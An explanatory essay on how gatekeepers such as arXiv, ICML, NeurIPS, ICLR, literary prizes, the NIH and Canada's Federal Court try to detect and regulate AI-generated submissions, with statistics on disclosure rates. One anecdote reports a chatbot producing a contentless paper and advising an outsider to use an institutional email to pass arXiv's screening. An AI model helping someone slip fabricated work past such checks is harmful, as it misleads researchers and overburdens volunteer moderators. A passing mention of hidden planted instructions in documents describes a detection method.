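# How gatekeepers enforce bans on AI-generated submissions, and what it costs

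## What the bans are for and who enforces them

A ban on AI-generated submissions is a gatekeeper's rule against some or all work made with generative AI, which is software that produces text, pictures or sound on request. Gatekeepers are bodies that decide which submissions to accept. Such bans multiplied after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and scientific journals, academic conferences, literary prizes, broadcasters, research funders and courts now have them. Some bans forbid any use of generative AI, some forbid drafting with it but allow submitters to correct their grammar with it, and some forbid only output that nobody checked. Many gatekeepers have a disclosure rule, which allows certain uses as long as the submitter declares them.

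Journals and conferences protect the scientific record, the published findings that later researchers build on. Preprint servers, websites that post papers before other scientists have reviewed them, do the same job less strictly. An empty or false paper wastes the time of anyone who relies on it. It also distorts careers, because universities hire and promote partly by counting publications and citations. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders worry in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that academic credit will go to the researchers most willing to cheat.

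Contests, prizes and fiction magazines ban AI-generated work to keep the competition for their few places fair. Schneier and Sanders argue that an undetected machine-written story harms both human authors, who face more competition, and readers, who may feel defrauded when they find out. Broadcasters use bans to protect the trust of listeners, who cannot check for themselves whether a voice on the radio is a real person's.

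Research funders hand out public money based on a written plan, which is supposed to show that the applicant understands the problem and can do the work. A panel that unknowingly scores a model's ideas learns little about either. Courts protect the truth of evidence. A judge rules on what the parties file, so an invented precedent can mislead the court, and the other side's lawyers must spend paid hours discovering that the case does not exist. According to Schneier and Sanders, many of the AI-written filings now reaching courts come from people who represent themselves. Unlike a magazine, which can close its inbox for a month, a court can hardly refuse filings from people with a claim.

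The people who already read the submissions also have to enforce the bans. They are editors, unpaid reviewers, contest judges and court clerks, and few of them took the job to investigate anyone.

### Cheap to write, slow to read

The effort of writing used to limit the number of submissions without anyone having to filter them. Schneier and Sanders argue that generative AI has removed this limit, while recipients read no faster. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic publishing in the age of AI from content to trust* (2026) describes the same shift from the publishers' side, where content becomes easy to produce but still takes a lot of effort to scrutinise.

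Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers on arXiv, a preprint server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg built in 1991. Before a paper appears, volunteer moderators check that it is research, belongs in its category and meets basic scholarly standards. They do not review it as a journal would.

Ginsparg gave the researcher Ranjit Singh an example of how quickly an outsider can now produce something that looks like a real paper (Singh 2025). On a hiking trail, Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. The chatbot wrote an abstract, then a complete paper with figures and references, then instructions for submitting it to arXiv, including advice to register with an institutional email address. This took under five minutes, and the son supplied no technical content.

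Moderators used to catch such papers by skimming abstracts, a method Ginsparg calls a "one look approximation to peer review." A moderator who knew the field could skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and notice the ones whose authors had clearly never read the literature. Clumsy prose made those papers easier to spot. Now the abstract and any single paragraph read well, so the moderator has to follow the argument to find that steps are missing.

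Meanwhile, submissions to arXiv have grown. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement on arXiv's blog, gave the counts for three Septembers. In Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reported the first month above 30,000, and *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported the latest record.

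| Period | Submissions to arXiv in a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | Boboris |
| 2020 (monthly average) | about 15,000 | Times Higher Education |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | Boboris |
| September 2025 | about 26,000 | Singh |
| March 2026 | over 30,000 | Times Higher Education |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | Boboris |
| October 2026 | 42,152 | Times Higher Education |

Submissions to arXiv doubled over the eight years to September 2024, growing about 10% a year. They then nearly doubled again in two years, growing about 40% a year. ChatGPT had been out for almost two years by September 2024, yet arXiv received no more papers that month than the 20,710 it had received in October 2023. This fits Boboris's explanation that AI tools have become more capable and easier to get.

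There is less data on the workload of the people who read submissions, but it also suggests an increase. arXiv had 205 moderators in 2023, or about 85 new papers a month for each. The same number of moderators would have had nearly 200 each in September 2026. arXiv also received about 2,500 support tickets a month in 2023, which are queries and complaints that staff and moderators must answer. Boboris puts the number at almost 9,000 for September 2026. If the two figures count the same thing, tickets have grown faster than papers.

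These figures don't measure how many authors broke the rules, because arXiv allows authors to use AI if they report significant use and take responsibility for the contents. A physicist whose code now takes a day instead of a month will write more papers without breaking any rule. Rejections are better evidence of trouble. In Ginsparg's data, the rejection rate was low and stable for years but has climbed since 2023. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the number of papers held back for a closer look had risen even faster.

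Accounts differ on who is behind the flood. In 2025, Ginsparg blamed mostly new submitters, some padding their CVs and some sincerely convinced by a chatbot that they had made a discovery. A year later Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, pointed to a fairly small group of authors who each submit many weak papers. 404 Media quotes him as saying that other people's papers can wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026). Both may be right, but the two groups call for different remedies. ArXiv could vet newcomers or cap the number of papers per person, but neither measure would do much about the other group.

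### How a gatekeeper can find out

To learn how a submission was made, a gatekeeper can ask the submitter, infer the answer from the finished work, look for a trace that someone else can check, or examine a record of the process.

The cheapest way to enforce a ban is to ask submitters whether they used AI. A form with a tick-box costs almost nothing and lets honest people explain what they did. It works only if submitters answer honestly and understand the question. Someone who used a model to smooth the English of a finished draft may not think of that as using AI.

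Inference means judging from the text, sound or image alone. Editors rely on their own impression of the work, while AI detectors are software that estimates from its patterns whether a model produced it. Ginsparg has tried out filters for arXiv that look at the density of the text, the pattern of common small words, the bullet-point structure that chatbots favour and faint signs of machine translation. Nothing in the paper shows whether a filter's estimate is right. Fortune's *How can you tell if AI wrote something* (2025) adds that methods which do well in controlled tests can fail in practice, where the model is often unknown or has changed since the test. Ginsparg wants to use such filters only to pick out papers that deserve human review.

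A checkable trace is something specific that a second person can verify. The plainest is the hallucinated reference, a model's citation of a paper or court case that does not exist, which anyone can check by searching for the source. Another is a chatbot's remark that the author forgot to delete. Dietterich's examples, in Times Higher Education, include a note that the data in a table are only illustrative and that the author should fill in the real numbers. Gatekeepers can also use a planted phrase, an odd wording that a hidden instruction in a document asks any model to repeat, so that they can recognize copied output.

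A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's maker builds into its output, and a matching tool can verify it. According to Fortune, this works only if the maker cooperates and has the watermark switched on.

Traces are strong evidence, but only of specific lapses. A fake reference shows that the author did not check the reference list, but not who wrote the rest of the paper. Careful rule-breakers leave no trace. arXiv still relies on traces to impose its heaviest penalty, a one-year suspension, and uses its detection algorithm to pick out suspect papers.

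The remaining way is to look at a provenance record, which shows how the work was made. It can consist of dated drafts, a document's edit history, the separate tracks of a recording, or metadata that a camera signs cryptographically when it takes the picture. Unlike the finished work, such a record is direct evidence of how the work was made. But requiring one puts the burden of proof on the submitter, and a poet who writes in pencil and throws the drafts away has no record to show.

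Gatekeepers can also trust authors instead of trying to detect AI use. arXiv long worked this way. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), Sigurðsson says that early users guarded their reputations, and that an established author's next paper still usually passes unless something raises a concern. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or software can keep telling human fiction from machine fiction, and conclude that outlets which want only human work will have to restrict themselves to authors they trust. That would make it harder for unknown writers to get published.

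### Three rates

A submission is flagged when a detector result or some other sign marks it for checking. A flag is not a finding of guilt. How far to trust one depends on three quantities that people easily confuse. Suppose 1,000 people enter a short-story contest that bans AI, and 100 of them use it anyway.

- The base rate is the share of all submissions that break the rule: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
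- The detection rate is the share of rule-breaking submissions that a screen flags: if it flags 80 of those 100, the rate is 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding submissions that the screen wrongly flags: if it flags 9 of the 900 honest stories, the rate is 1%.

The false positive rate is the share of honest entrants whom the screen flags. A contest can estimate it by running the screen on stories from before 2020, when no chatbot could have written them, and can estimate the detection rate by running the screen on stories it generates with a model. The base rate, the share of entrants who submit AI-generated stories, is harder to estimate because those entrants have good reason to hide it.

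### Three complaints in one rule

Gatekeepers tend to give several reasons for a ban at once. In its explanation of its new limits, which Gault quotes, arXiv groups together "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies split into several articles, and dense papers written by AI. It is objecting that the work is bad, that it is not the submitter's own, and that there is too much of it.

A reader can judge whether work is bad without knowing where it came from. A legal brief that cites an imaginary case is bad even if a lawyer made the case up without AI. "Slop", the popular word for poor AI output, blurs the distinction between quality and origin. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* that people can judge human-written text to be slop, and that plenty of AI text does not read as slop. An editor who bans AI to keep out bad writing will therefore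 turn away some good work and still have to read a lot of bad human prose.

Of the three complaints, only the one that work is not the submitter's own requires knowing how the work was made. This complaint matters most in contests, where a brilliant machine-written story does more damage than a dull one because it might win. It matters less in science, where arXiv holds authors responsible for everything in a paper however they produced it, and where help with writing is not new. Schneier and Sanders observe that well-funded researchers could always hire people to help write their papers, and that for many authors whose first language is not English, this help was necessary but expensive. A ban that covers AI-polished text, which a person wrote and a model then edited for language, removes the cheap form of this help but still lets authors pay people for it.

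Volume is a problem even when every submission is sound and honestly made. Sigurðsson expects many papers that are correct "but that nobody cares about", and each still takes up a moderator's time. Some gatekeepers have capped submissions per person because limiting volume only requires them to count.

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that slop is worth studying and lists three typical features: it looks more competent than it is, it takes far less effort than the same thing would without AI, and people can mass-produce it. These features help explain why the complaints so often arrive together. Bad work that looks competent is slow to recognise, the lack of effort seems unfair to those who did the work themselves, and mass production fills the inbox.

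The scientist Prachee Avasthi attacked arXiv's cap the day after it took effect, arguing that it ties the amount of science on record to the hours of volunteer moderators, and that research done with AI tools is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results. The post (Avasthi, 2026) opens by disclosing that Avasthi "ranted to Claude", Anthropic's chatbot, had it organise the grievances into a post, then argued with it and revised the draft. The complaints are Avasthi's, but Claude did much of the drafting, so a ban on AI drafting would exclude the post even though a disclosure rule would allow it.

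## Deciding what to forbid

A strict ban on AI use is not necessarily easier to enforce than a loose one, because enforcing each requires establishing a different fact, and some of these facts leave no evidence.

| Rule | What it protects | Who bears the burden | What could prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | Competition between people; confidential papers | Anyone whose ordinary software has AI built in | Any trace of AI, though help with ideas may leave none |
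| No AI-written text | The submitter's authorship of the words | Writers who need a translation; honest writers without drafts | Chatbot leftovers; drafts that contradict the submitter's account |
| AI for polishing only | Authorship, while allowing help with language | Submitters who must guess where polishing ends | A comparison of versions from before and after the AI edits |
| Any use, if declared | Readers' knowledge of how the author worked | Honest users, who do the paperwork and may attract suspicion | Proof of a use that the submitter did not declare |
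| Any use, if the submitter answers for the result | The accuracy of the work | Readers, who have to find the mistakes | The mistake itself, such as a hallucinated reference |

### No AI at any stage

The Bath Novel Award's *Prize terms and submissions information* excludes work "originated, written or edited by artificial intelligence." The Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival's short story contest goes further and bars entrants from using tools based on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots, to write, edit or summarise, or to "otherwise assist" in preparing a story.

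Such rules are easy to understand, and a single proven use is enough to establish a violation. But they forbid things that nobody minds. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) calls the festival's stance "a bit idealistic", since even a Google search now comes with an AI overview. A writer who checks the year of a hurricane that way has arguably let an LLM assist, and nothing in the story would show it. If most entrants technically break a rule, the organisers end up choosing whom to accuse.

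The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) dealt with this problem by writing an exception. Under its Policy A, the scientists who reviewed papers for the conference in 2026 could not use LLMs at any stage, except inadvertently in tools such as web search and spelling checkers. The exception spares harmless users, but it depends on the reviewer's intent. Searching the web for a question about the paper in the hope of getting an AI overview breaks the rule, even though seeing an overview by chance does not.

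Policy A applied to only some papers and reviewers. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, the organisers had surveyed the community twice and concluded that any single rule would alienate large parts of it. So they let authors choose whether their paper required Policy A or allowed a looser Policy B, and asked reviewers which they preferred. They assigned A to every reviewer who preferred it and could also assign it to those who preferred B. Each reviewer followed one policy for every paper they reviewed. Reviewers whose own papers required Policy A had to be willing to follow it too, so nobody could demand AI-free reviews while using AI to review other people's work.

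### No AI-written text

A somewhat looser rule forbids only text that a model wrote. The Caine Prize, a £10,000 annual award for a short story by an African writer, adopted one for 2027. The trustees announced an AI Use Policy on the prize's *Press* page in November 2026, together with their decision to uphold a winner's award after a magazine article raised suspicions that the winner had used AI. Opportunities For Africans' *The Caine Prize Award 2027 for African Writing (£10,000 Cash Prize)* (2026) lists the entry criteria, which exclude AI-generated stories and stories translated with AI.

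Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software, gives more detail about the prize's rules in its news post *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). A generated story stays ineligible even if the writer edits or rewrites it, but writers may use grammar and spelling tools. The writer also has to consent before anyone runs a story through an AI detector.

Barring edited AI text closes a loophole, but it makes the rule depend on how the story began. A writer might generate a draft and rework it until no AI sentence is left, so the early drafts become the main evidence. The prize's other rules make that evidence hard to get. Only publishers can enter stories, and they must make the AI declaration. The publisher cannot be the author, so the person declaring may never have seen the writer at work. Entries can also be up to three years old, and a writer who published a story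 in late 2023 had no reason to keep drafts for a rule that did not exist yet. The prize will ask writers for their own declaration only if they are shortlisted.

Courts have a different reason to insist on a person's own words. A witness statement is evidence of what someone saw or remembers, so a model that polishes "I think the car was blue" into "The car was blue" has changed the evidence. A practice note of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in force from February 2025, barred the use of generative AI to produce the content of affidavits and witness statements or to rephrase a witness's evidence, but did not bar ordinary spelling and grammar correction. Unlike a contest, a court can also question a witness under oath about how they prepared the statement.

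The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, used vaguer wording. In a July 2025 notice that also capped applications per researcher, it said it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicant's original ideas. Emory University's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* quotes the phrase, which also applies to single sections of an application. The rule took effect on 25 September 2025, and UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions* lists it as still in force. The University of Utah's *NIH NOT-OD-25-132* says applicants may use AI for "limited aspects" of preparation.

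Neither "substantially" nor "limited" sets a boundary, and "developed" could refer to the ideas or to the text. Suppose one applicant designs a study and has a model write up the methods from notes, while another takes the whole idea from a model but writes every word. The second applicant seems the worse offender because the notice is about original ideas, but a screen that checks only the text would catch the first.

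### Polishing only

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) tried to allow AI help with language while keeping the writing human in position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting results. Its 2026 call for these papers required human authors to write the text substantially themselves and allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule. The track's chairs explained in a later post (NeurIPS, 2026) that AI-generated text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, which leaves reviewers with the work of checking it.

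In the same post, the chairs sorted ten uses of AI by whether the rule allowed them.

| Clearly allowed | Borderline | Clearly forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Heavy line editing | Writing a passage from a one-sentence plan |
| Light copy-editing | Reorganising paragraphs or the argument's presentation | Changing claims, reasoning or framing |
| | Repeated rounds of human and AI revision | Writing an original passage |
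| | Translation | Having a person make minor edits to an AI-written passage |

The list is much more useful than the original phrase, whose terms the chairs called "inherently ambiguous". But they published it on 2 June 2026, nearly four weeks after the paper deadline. An author who had asked a model to reorganise some paragraphs learned only then that this was borderline.

The chairs asked some authors under suspicion to prove that they had complied. These authors had to share a version history and identify a version from before the AI edits, one from just after the most substantial edits, and the final paper. They then had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its work afterwards. This is good evidence that the ideas were the authors' own, but it doesn't show that the AI's role was peripheral. An author could pass the check even if a model had rephrased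 every sentence of the paper without adding an idea.

ICML's Policy B allowed reviewers to use AI for some tasks, but not to judge the paper. They could give the paper to an LLM that did not train on their data and kept the data only for a limited time. They could ask it clarifying questions, use it to look for related work and have it polish the finished review. They could not ask it to summarise the paper, list strengths and weaknesses, outline the review or suggest questions for the authors.

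The purpose is clear enough, but a reviewer can do all of these things in the same chat window. Policy B allowed a clarifying question such as "What is the main result?" but forbade "Summarise this paper", even though the two answers may be nearly identical. It did not require reviewers to hand over the chat log, which is the only way to tell which question they asked.

Under the *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), reviewers who use an LLM for any part of a review must submit the assessment they first wrote themselves, along with their exchanges with the model. The organisers can then compare the reviewer's original assessment with the final review, and they treat a substantial mismatch as misrepresentation. This check only covers reviewers who admit using an LLM, because a reviewer who has a model write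 everything and declares nothing submits nothing to compare. Honest reviewers do the extra work, and ICLR encourages them to skip the LLM and send their unpolished text.

### Declared use and answering for the result

ICLR has preferred requiring authors to disclose LLM use to banning it. In 2026, authors had to disclose any use, both in the paper and on the submission form. They could submit even research that an LLM had produced entirely, as long as a human author was accountable for it.

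A rule that covers "any use" of AI is clear, but it treats correcting a comma the same as generating a hypothesis. ICLR did not enforce it that literally. When people complained about AI-written papers, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject (reject without full review) papers with extensive undisclosed use. Because detectors make mistakes, it would act only if a senior member of the reviewing team found concrete evidence, such as hallucinated references. An author who used a chatbot to fix grammar without disclosing it broke the rule but was unlikely to be penalized.

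ICLR's newer *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* replaces "any use" with a list of tasks. Authors must disclose AI help with tasks such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, proving mathematical claims, interpreting results and translation. ICLR only recommends disclosure for other tasks, including brainstorming, editing for readability and even drafting parts of the paper. It evidently cares more about who did the scientific thinking than about who wrote the sentences. But some entries overlap. Authors must disclose AI help to "implement methods" but need not disclose help to "create or edit software code", and in machine learning, people mostly implement methods by writing code.

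The loosest rule applies to authors in the NeurIPS main track. According to the handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), they may use any tool to prepare and write a paper, provided everything in it is correct and original. They have to describe their use of an LLM only if it is an important, original or non-standard part of their method, and need not mention help with editing or basic coding.

Under this rule, a hallucinated reference is a breach whether a person or an AI wrote it. But the rule does nothing about papers that are sound but trivial, and it would be of little use in a fiction contest, where an invented fact is not a mistake. It also leaves reviewers to find the errors, a burden that the chairs of the position paper track objected to.

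These rules differ widely on translation. If a writer drafts a story in Portuguese and has a model translate it into English, the Caine Prize excludes it. The NeurIPS chairs treated the same use as borderline in a position paper. ICLR's newer policy allows it but requires the author to declare it, and the main track of NeurIPS lets authors use any tool.

### Origin and delegation

Gatekeepers who suspect a breach often use an AI detector. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that detectors measure the wrong thing for most academic rules. Detectors estimate a text's origin, but the rules mostly concern disclosure, confidentiality and delegation, meaning whether someone handed AI the work they should have done themselves.

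They illustrate this with two reviewers. One writes a full assessment and asks a model to correct the English, which most conferences allow. The other pastes a confidential manuscript into a consumer chatbot, which breaks the rules, but writes every word of the review personally. A detector will rate the first review as more likely to be AI-generated. A more accurate detector would not help, because only the first review contains a model's wording.

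Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose testing one hypothesis against another. The null hypothesis is that the submitter worked in a way that the rule permits, and the alternative is that they worked in a way it prohibits. The procedure takes the form

D(x, d, t, ρ, π, e) → r

where x is the submitted work, d the field, t the task, ρ the person's role, π the rule that applies and e any evidence beyond the work itself. The result r is a report that someone can dispute. It gives, for example, the estimated probability of a breach, the evidence used and missing, and the conditions under which the estimate holds. It may also conclude that the evidence is insufficient. An ordinary detector uses only x.

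Most of the improvement would have to come from e. At one extreme, the gatekeeper has only the text. A declaration adds an account to check the text against, and records from an approved tool add more evidence. With a nearly complete record of the work, the gatekeeper can see how it was done instead of inferring it.

NeurIPS set up something close to this in 2026, as an experiment on how reviewers use LLMs. It built an LLM into OpenReview, the reviewing website, and randomly decided for each paper whether a participating reviewer could use it. Main-track reviewers could use no other LLM. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia favour such arrangements because the approved tool keeps a log, so model-like text that the log doesn't account for points to a forbidden tool. The rules differed by track, however. NeurIPS forbade reviewers in the evaluations and datasets track to use any LLM, and reviewers of position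 papers had to promise not to write their reviews with AI.

The argument about delegation is convincing for peer review, where the rules allow a lot of AI use and the worst breaches may be undetectable in the text. It applies less to fiction contests, because Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia accept that origin is the right thing to measure when the rule is simply "no AI-generated content", and the rules of literary prizes are close to that.

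Their proposal is also untested. They describe but have not run an experiment in which researchers would produce reviews in permitted and prohibited ways and see whether the extra evidence helps tell them apart. Some of the evidence they list is weak by itself. A missing draft may suggest that a model wrote the review, but a reviewer who types straight into the form has no draft either. Stronger evidence is more intrusive, and they warn that a conference that logs reviewers' keystrokes "has traded one governance failure for another."

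Even with good records, a reviewer who pasted the manuscript into a chatbot but copied none of its output would probably escape detection. A phrase planted in the manuscript would not help, because it would not appear in the review. The usual objection to narrow rules is that they are harder to enforce the more closely they target harmful conduct. Broad rules are easier to apply but also forbid harmless use.

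The chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track chose a broad rule. They argued that authors who use AI heavily but responsibly often look like those who use it irresponsibly, and that the research community should not bear the burden of finer distinctions. This is reasonable where a broad rule does little harm to responsible users, as in a story contest that nobody has to enter. It is harder to defend in a journal or a funding competition, where careers depend on the outcome and many applicants need help with their English.

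### A test for the draft

Before adopting a rule, drafters can ask whether a fair outsider could tell a breach from compliance, given all the evidence the gatekeeper could realistically obtain. The person should be an outsider because the drafters already know what they meant.

The NIH's wording is too vague. Two fair readers could see every draft and every prompt and still disagree about whether AI had "substantially developed" a section. Examples would settle the matter if applicants saw them before they applied.

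Policy B fails mainly because organisers lack the evidence to enforce it. An outsider could usually tell from the chat log whether a reviewer had asked for a list of weaknesses, but the organisers do not have the log. They could require it, as ICLR does, or provide the chat tool themselves, as NeurIPS did. Otherwise they have to trust reviewers. The NeurIPS main-track rule is much easier to enforce because organisers can check whether a cited paper exists.

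Writers cannot prove that they followed a ban on AI at every stage, although a chatbot's remark left in a submission can prove that they broke it. Drafts may show how a story developed, but not that the writer never asked a chatbot to name a character. A gatekeeper with such a ban therefore cannot fairly require accused writers to prove their innocence.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia add several things that a drafter should write down even if the gatekeeper never buys a detector. One is a list of the uses that the rule leaves unclear, such as having a model expand a reviewer's bullet points into a full review. They suggest asking for disclosure in these cases instead of imposing a penalty. The rule should also specify which records the gatekeeper will keep and who may see them, what an accused person will be shown, and who decides an appeal. Finally, the drafter should set the highest acceptable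 false positive rate for each penalty before any cases arrive, because afterwards the organisers would know which people each choice would accuse.

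## Asking submitters to declare AI use

A declaration form may ask only whether the submitter used AI, or it may also ask which tool they used, for which task and in which part of the work. JAMA Network, the American Medical Association's family of journals, has asked authors and peer reviewers such questions since 2023, according to *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues. The questions cover any use of AI to create or edit a manuscript or prepare a review. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, reports that BMJ Group, another medical publisher, required authors to disclose and describe their AI use from April 2024. Most journals with a disclosure rule want a statement in the paper, usually in the methods or acknowledgements. The Association for Computing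 Machinery goes much further and asks for all AI chats related to the research.

Gatekeepers hope that a declaration will help reviewers decide what to check first, such as statistics run by a chatbot. A declaration also makes some breaches easier to prove. Under a rule against "substantial" AI drafting, organisers have to argue about what counts as substantial. But if an author declared no AI use and left a chatbot's remark in the text, organisers only have to show that the declaration was false.

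### What authors admit to

Few authors declare AI use when asked. *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.7% of 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals included a declaration of AI use. In earlier surveys, between 28% and 76% of researchers had reported using AI. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a researcher who uses a chatbot every week may still submit a paper prepared without one. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that many authors did not declare AI use when they should have.

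Authors declared AI use in 1.6% of manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals in 2023, rising to 4.2% in 2025, according to HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review*, which summarises an analysis of 82,829 manuscripts. The researchers later reported a peak of 6% in a reply to a letter about their study, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*. Peer reviewers declared AI use even less often than authors.

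Editors also learn little from the answers about the uses that worry them most. Half of the JAMA Network declarations were for language editing, 12% for statistical analysis and 8% for drafting content. Either few authors have chatbots draft their papers, or those who do are less willing to declare it.

With so few declarations, an editor learns almost nothing from a "no". Suppose a share *u* of authors used AI, a share *d* declared it, and everyone who declared it was telling the truth. The chance that an author who declared nothing used AI anyway is

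(*u* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

If *d* is BMJ Group's 5.7% and *u* is the lowest survey figure, 28%, an editor who reads "no" on the form should lower the estimated chance that the author used AI from 28% to 24%. With the highest survey figure for *u*, the chance falls from 76% to 75%.

### He and Bu's count

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in PNAS in February 2026) is the largest study of disclosure rules. He and Bu looked for AI policies at 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found them at about 70%. Of the journals with policies, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned authors from using AI, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. They found no policy at the other 1,529. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, while bans remained rare.

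He and Bu then estimated how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their method relies on the fact that models favour certain adjectives. For a group of abstracts, it treats the frequency of each adjective as a mixture:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

Here α is the estimated share of AI content in the group. Suppose an adjective makes up 1 in every 1,000 adjectives in human abstracts and 11 in every 1,000 in AI-written ones. If it makes up 3 in every 1,000 in a month's abstracts, then α is 0.2, or 20%. The actual estimate is the α that makes the observed frequencies of all the adjectives, taken together, most likely.

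The estimated share of AI content rose steeply from 2023. It rose about equally fast in journals with and without a policy, both overall and within each broad field of science. He and Bu got similar overall trends when they counted 110 words typical of chatbots and when they measured which words had become unexpectedly common since 2022. The trends matched less closely when they ran a sample through the AI detector ZeroGPT.

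The study did not test whether telling authors not to use AI has any effect. Nearly all the policies allowed AI use and required only a declaration, and there is little reason to expect such a rule to make authors use AI less. The 27 journals with bans were too few to analyse separately, so He and Bu grouped them with the thousands that required disclosure.

He and Bu also did not know when each journal adopted its policy. A journal that had one in January 2025 may have had none in 2023, when some of the papers in the sample came out. Even after a journal adopts a policy, months of review pass before it affects published papers. Both problems would make a real difference between the two groups harder to see.

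He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. They found such statements in 76 papers, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. They estimated that AI use was about 40 times as common as disclosure in that quarter, which implies that α was about 17%.

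That ratio is the study's best-known number, but it is a rough estimate. The method estimates α for a whole group and cannot identify the 40 papers, one of which disclosed AI use. It can mistake formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers for AI text. It also cannot distinguish polishing from drafting, so some authors may have had nothing to declare under their journal's rules. He and Bu searched only published text, so they would have missed declarations made in a cover letter or on a submission form. Even if half of the authors with no published disclosure had complied with their journal's rules, the ratio would still be about 20 to 1.

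It is unclear whether the policies made authors more open about using AI. Two thirds of the 76 disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. If the two groups published similar numbers of papers per journal, authors were no more likely to disclose AI use where the journal had a policy. But journals differ greatly in size, and the two thirds amounts to only about 50 papers. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported that disclosure rates did not differ significantly by policy, but the test in the paper itself concerned the growth of AI text.

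He and Bu are more hopeful, and suggest that the rising disclosure rate may mean policies are persuading some researchers to be open. Part of the rise would have happened anyway, because more authors were using AI. He and Bu also describe authors as cautious about disclosing. Alex Glynn, who works on research literacy at the University of Louisville, rejected that description in an interview for Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*. "I would describe it as a lie," Glynn said, comparing it to hiding a conflict of interest. Calling it a lie is fair when an author understood the question and answered falsely, but many authors in the study may never have been asked directly.

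### The Federal Court of Canada

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court, which hears immigration challenges and other federal matters, has required a signed declaration from anyone who files a document with AI-generated content. Under the current version of the court's notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), the declaration goes in the document's first paragraph and can be a single sentence identifying the AI-generated paragraphs. The rule applies to both lawyers and people who represent themselves.

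The test for declaring AI use is whether AI played a role like that of a co-author. Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the court's technology committee, gave examples in a YouTube video described in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024). The notice and his examples distinguish uses that must be declared from those that need not be, as follows.

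| What the litigant did | Declaration needed? |
|---|---|
| Pasted in a passage that AI wrote | Yes |
| Had AI assess the other side's argument and pasted in parts of the answer | Yes |
| Asked AI for the leading cases, then checked that each was real | Yes |
| Had AI translate a decision | Yes |
| Translated it personally and used AI for minor touch-ups | No |
| Had AI criticise a draft, then made the changes by hand | No |
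| Used a grammar checker | No |

The court wants the declaration mainly to warn the other side to check that the cited cases exist, which lawyers normally assume. To encourage honesty, the court promised in May 2024 not to hold a declaration, in itself, against the person who made it.

By November 2024, the court had received two declarations, one in English and one in French, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases. In CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*, Chief Justice Paul Crampton later put the total for 2024 at three or four in almost 28,000 filings. That is about one in 7,000, compared with about one in 18 manuscripts at BMJ Group. The count had reached only four or five when judges met representatives of the Canadian Bar Association in May 2025, according to the CBA's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). Yet more than half of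 those at a recent meeting on immigration law had indicated that they used AI. Some may have used it only for work that never reached the court, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

A few weeks earlier, the court had dealt with a lawyer who should have declared using AI. Wael Hussein and two relatives were challenging an immigration decision, and their lawyer had relied on Visto.ai, a research tool for Canadian immigration practitioners. The tool invented two cases and got a legal test wrong. When the court could not find the cases, it ordered the lawyer to supply copies. McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025) recounts that the lawyer at first called the cases "mis-cited". The lawyer admitted to using AI and not checking its output only after the court's fourth direction.

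In the Federal Court's *Order and Reasons* (2025), issued in June, Associate Judge Catherine Moore called AI a valid tool for lawyers but found that the lawyer in this case had tried to mislead the court. Moore wrote that the real issue was the failure to declare AI use, not the use itself. Moore ordered the lawyer, who had apologised and had not charged the clients, to pay $100 personally. In Moore's view, the government's lawyers had also made matters worse by never responding to the court's directions, and Moore did not want the government to profit from that.

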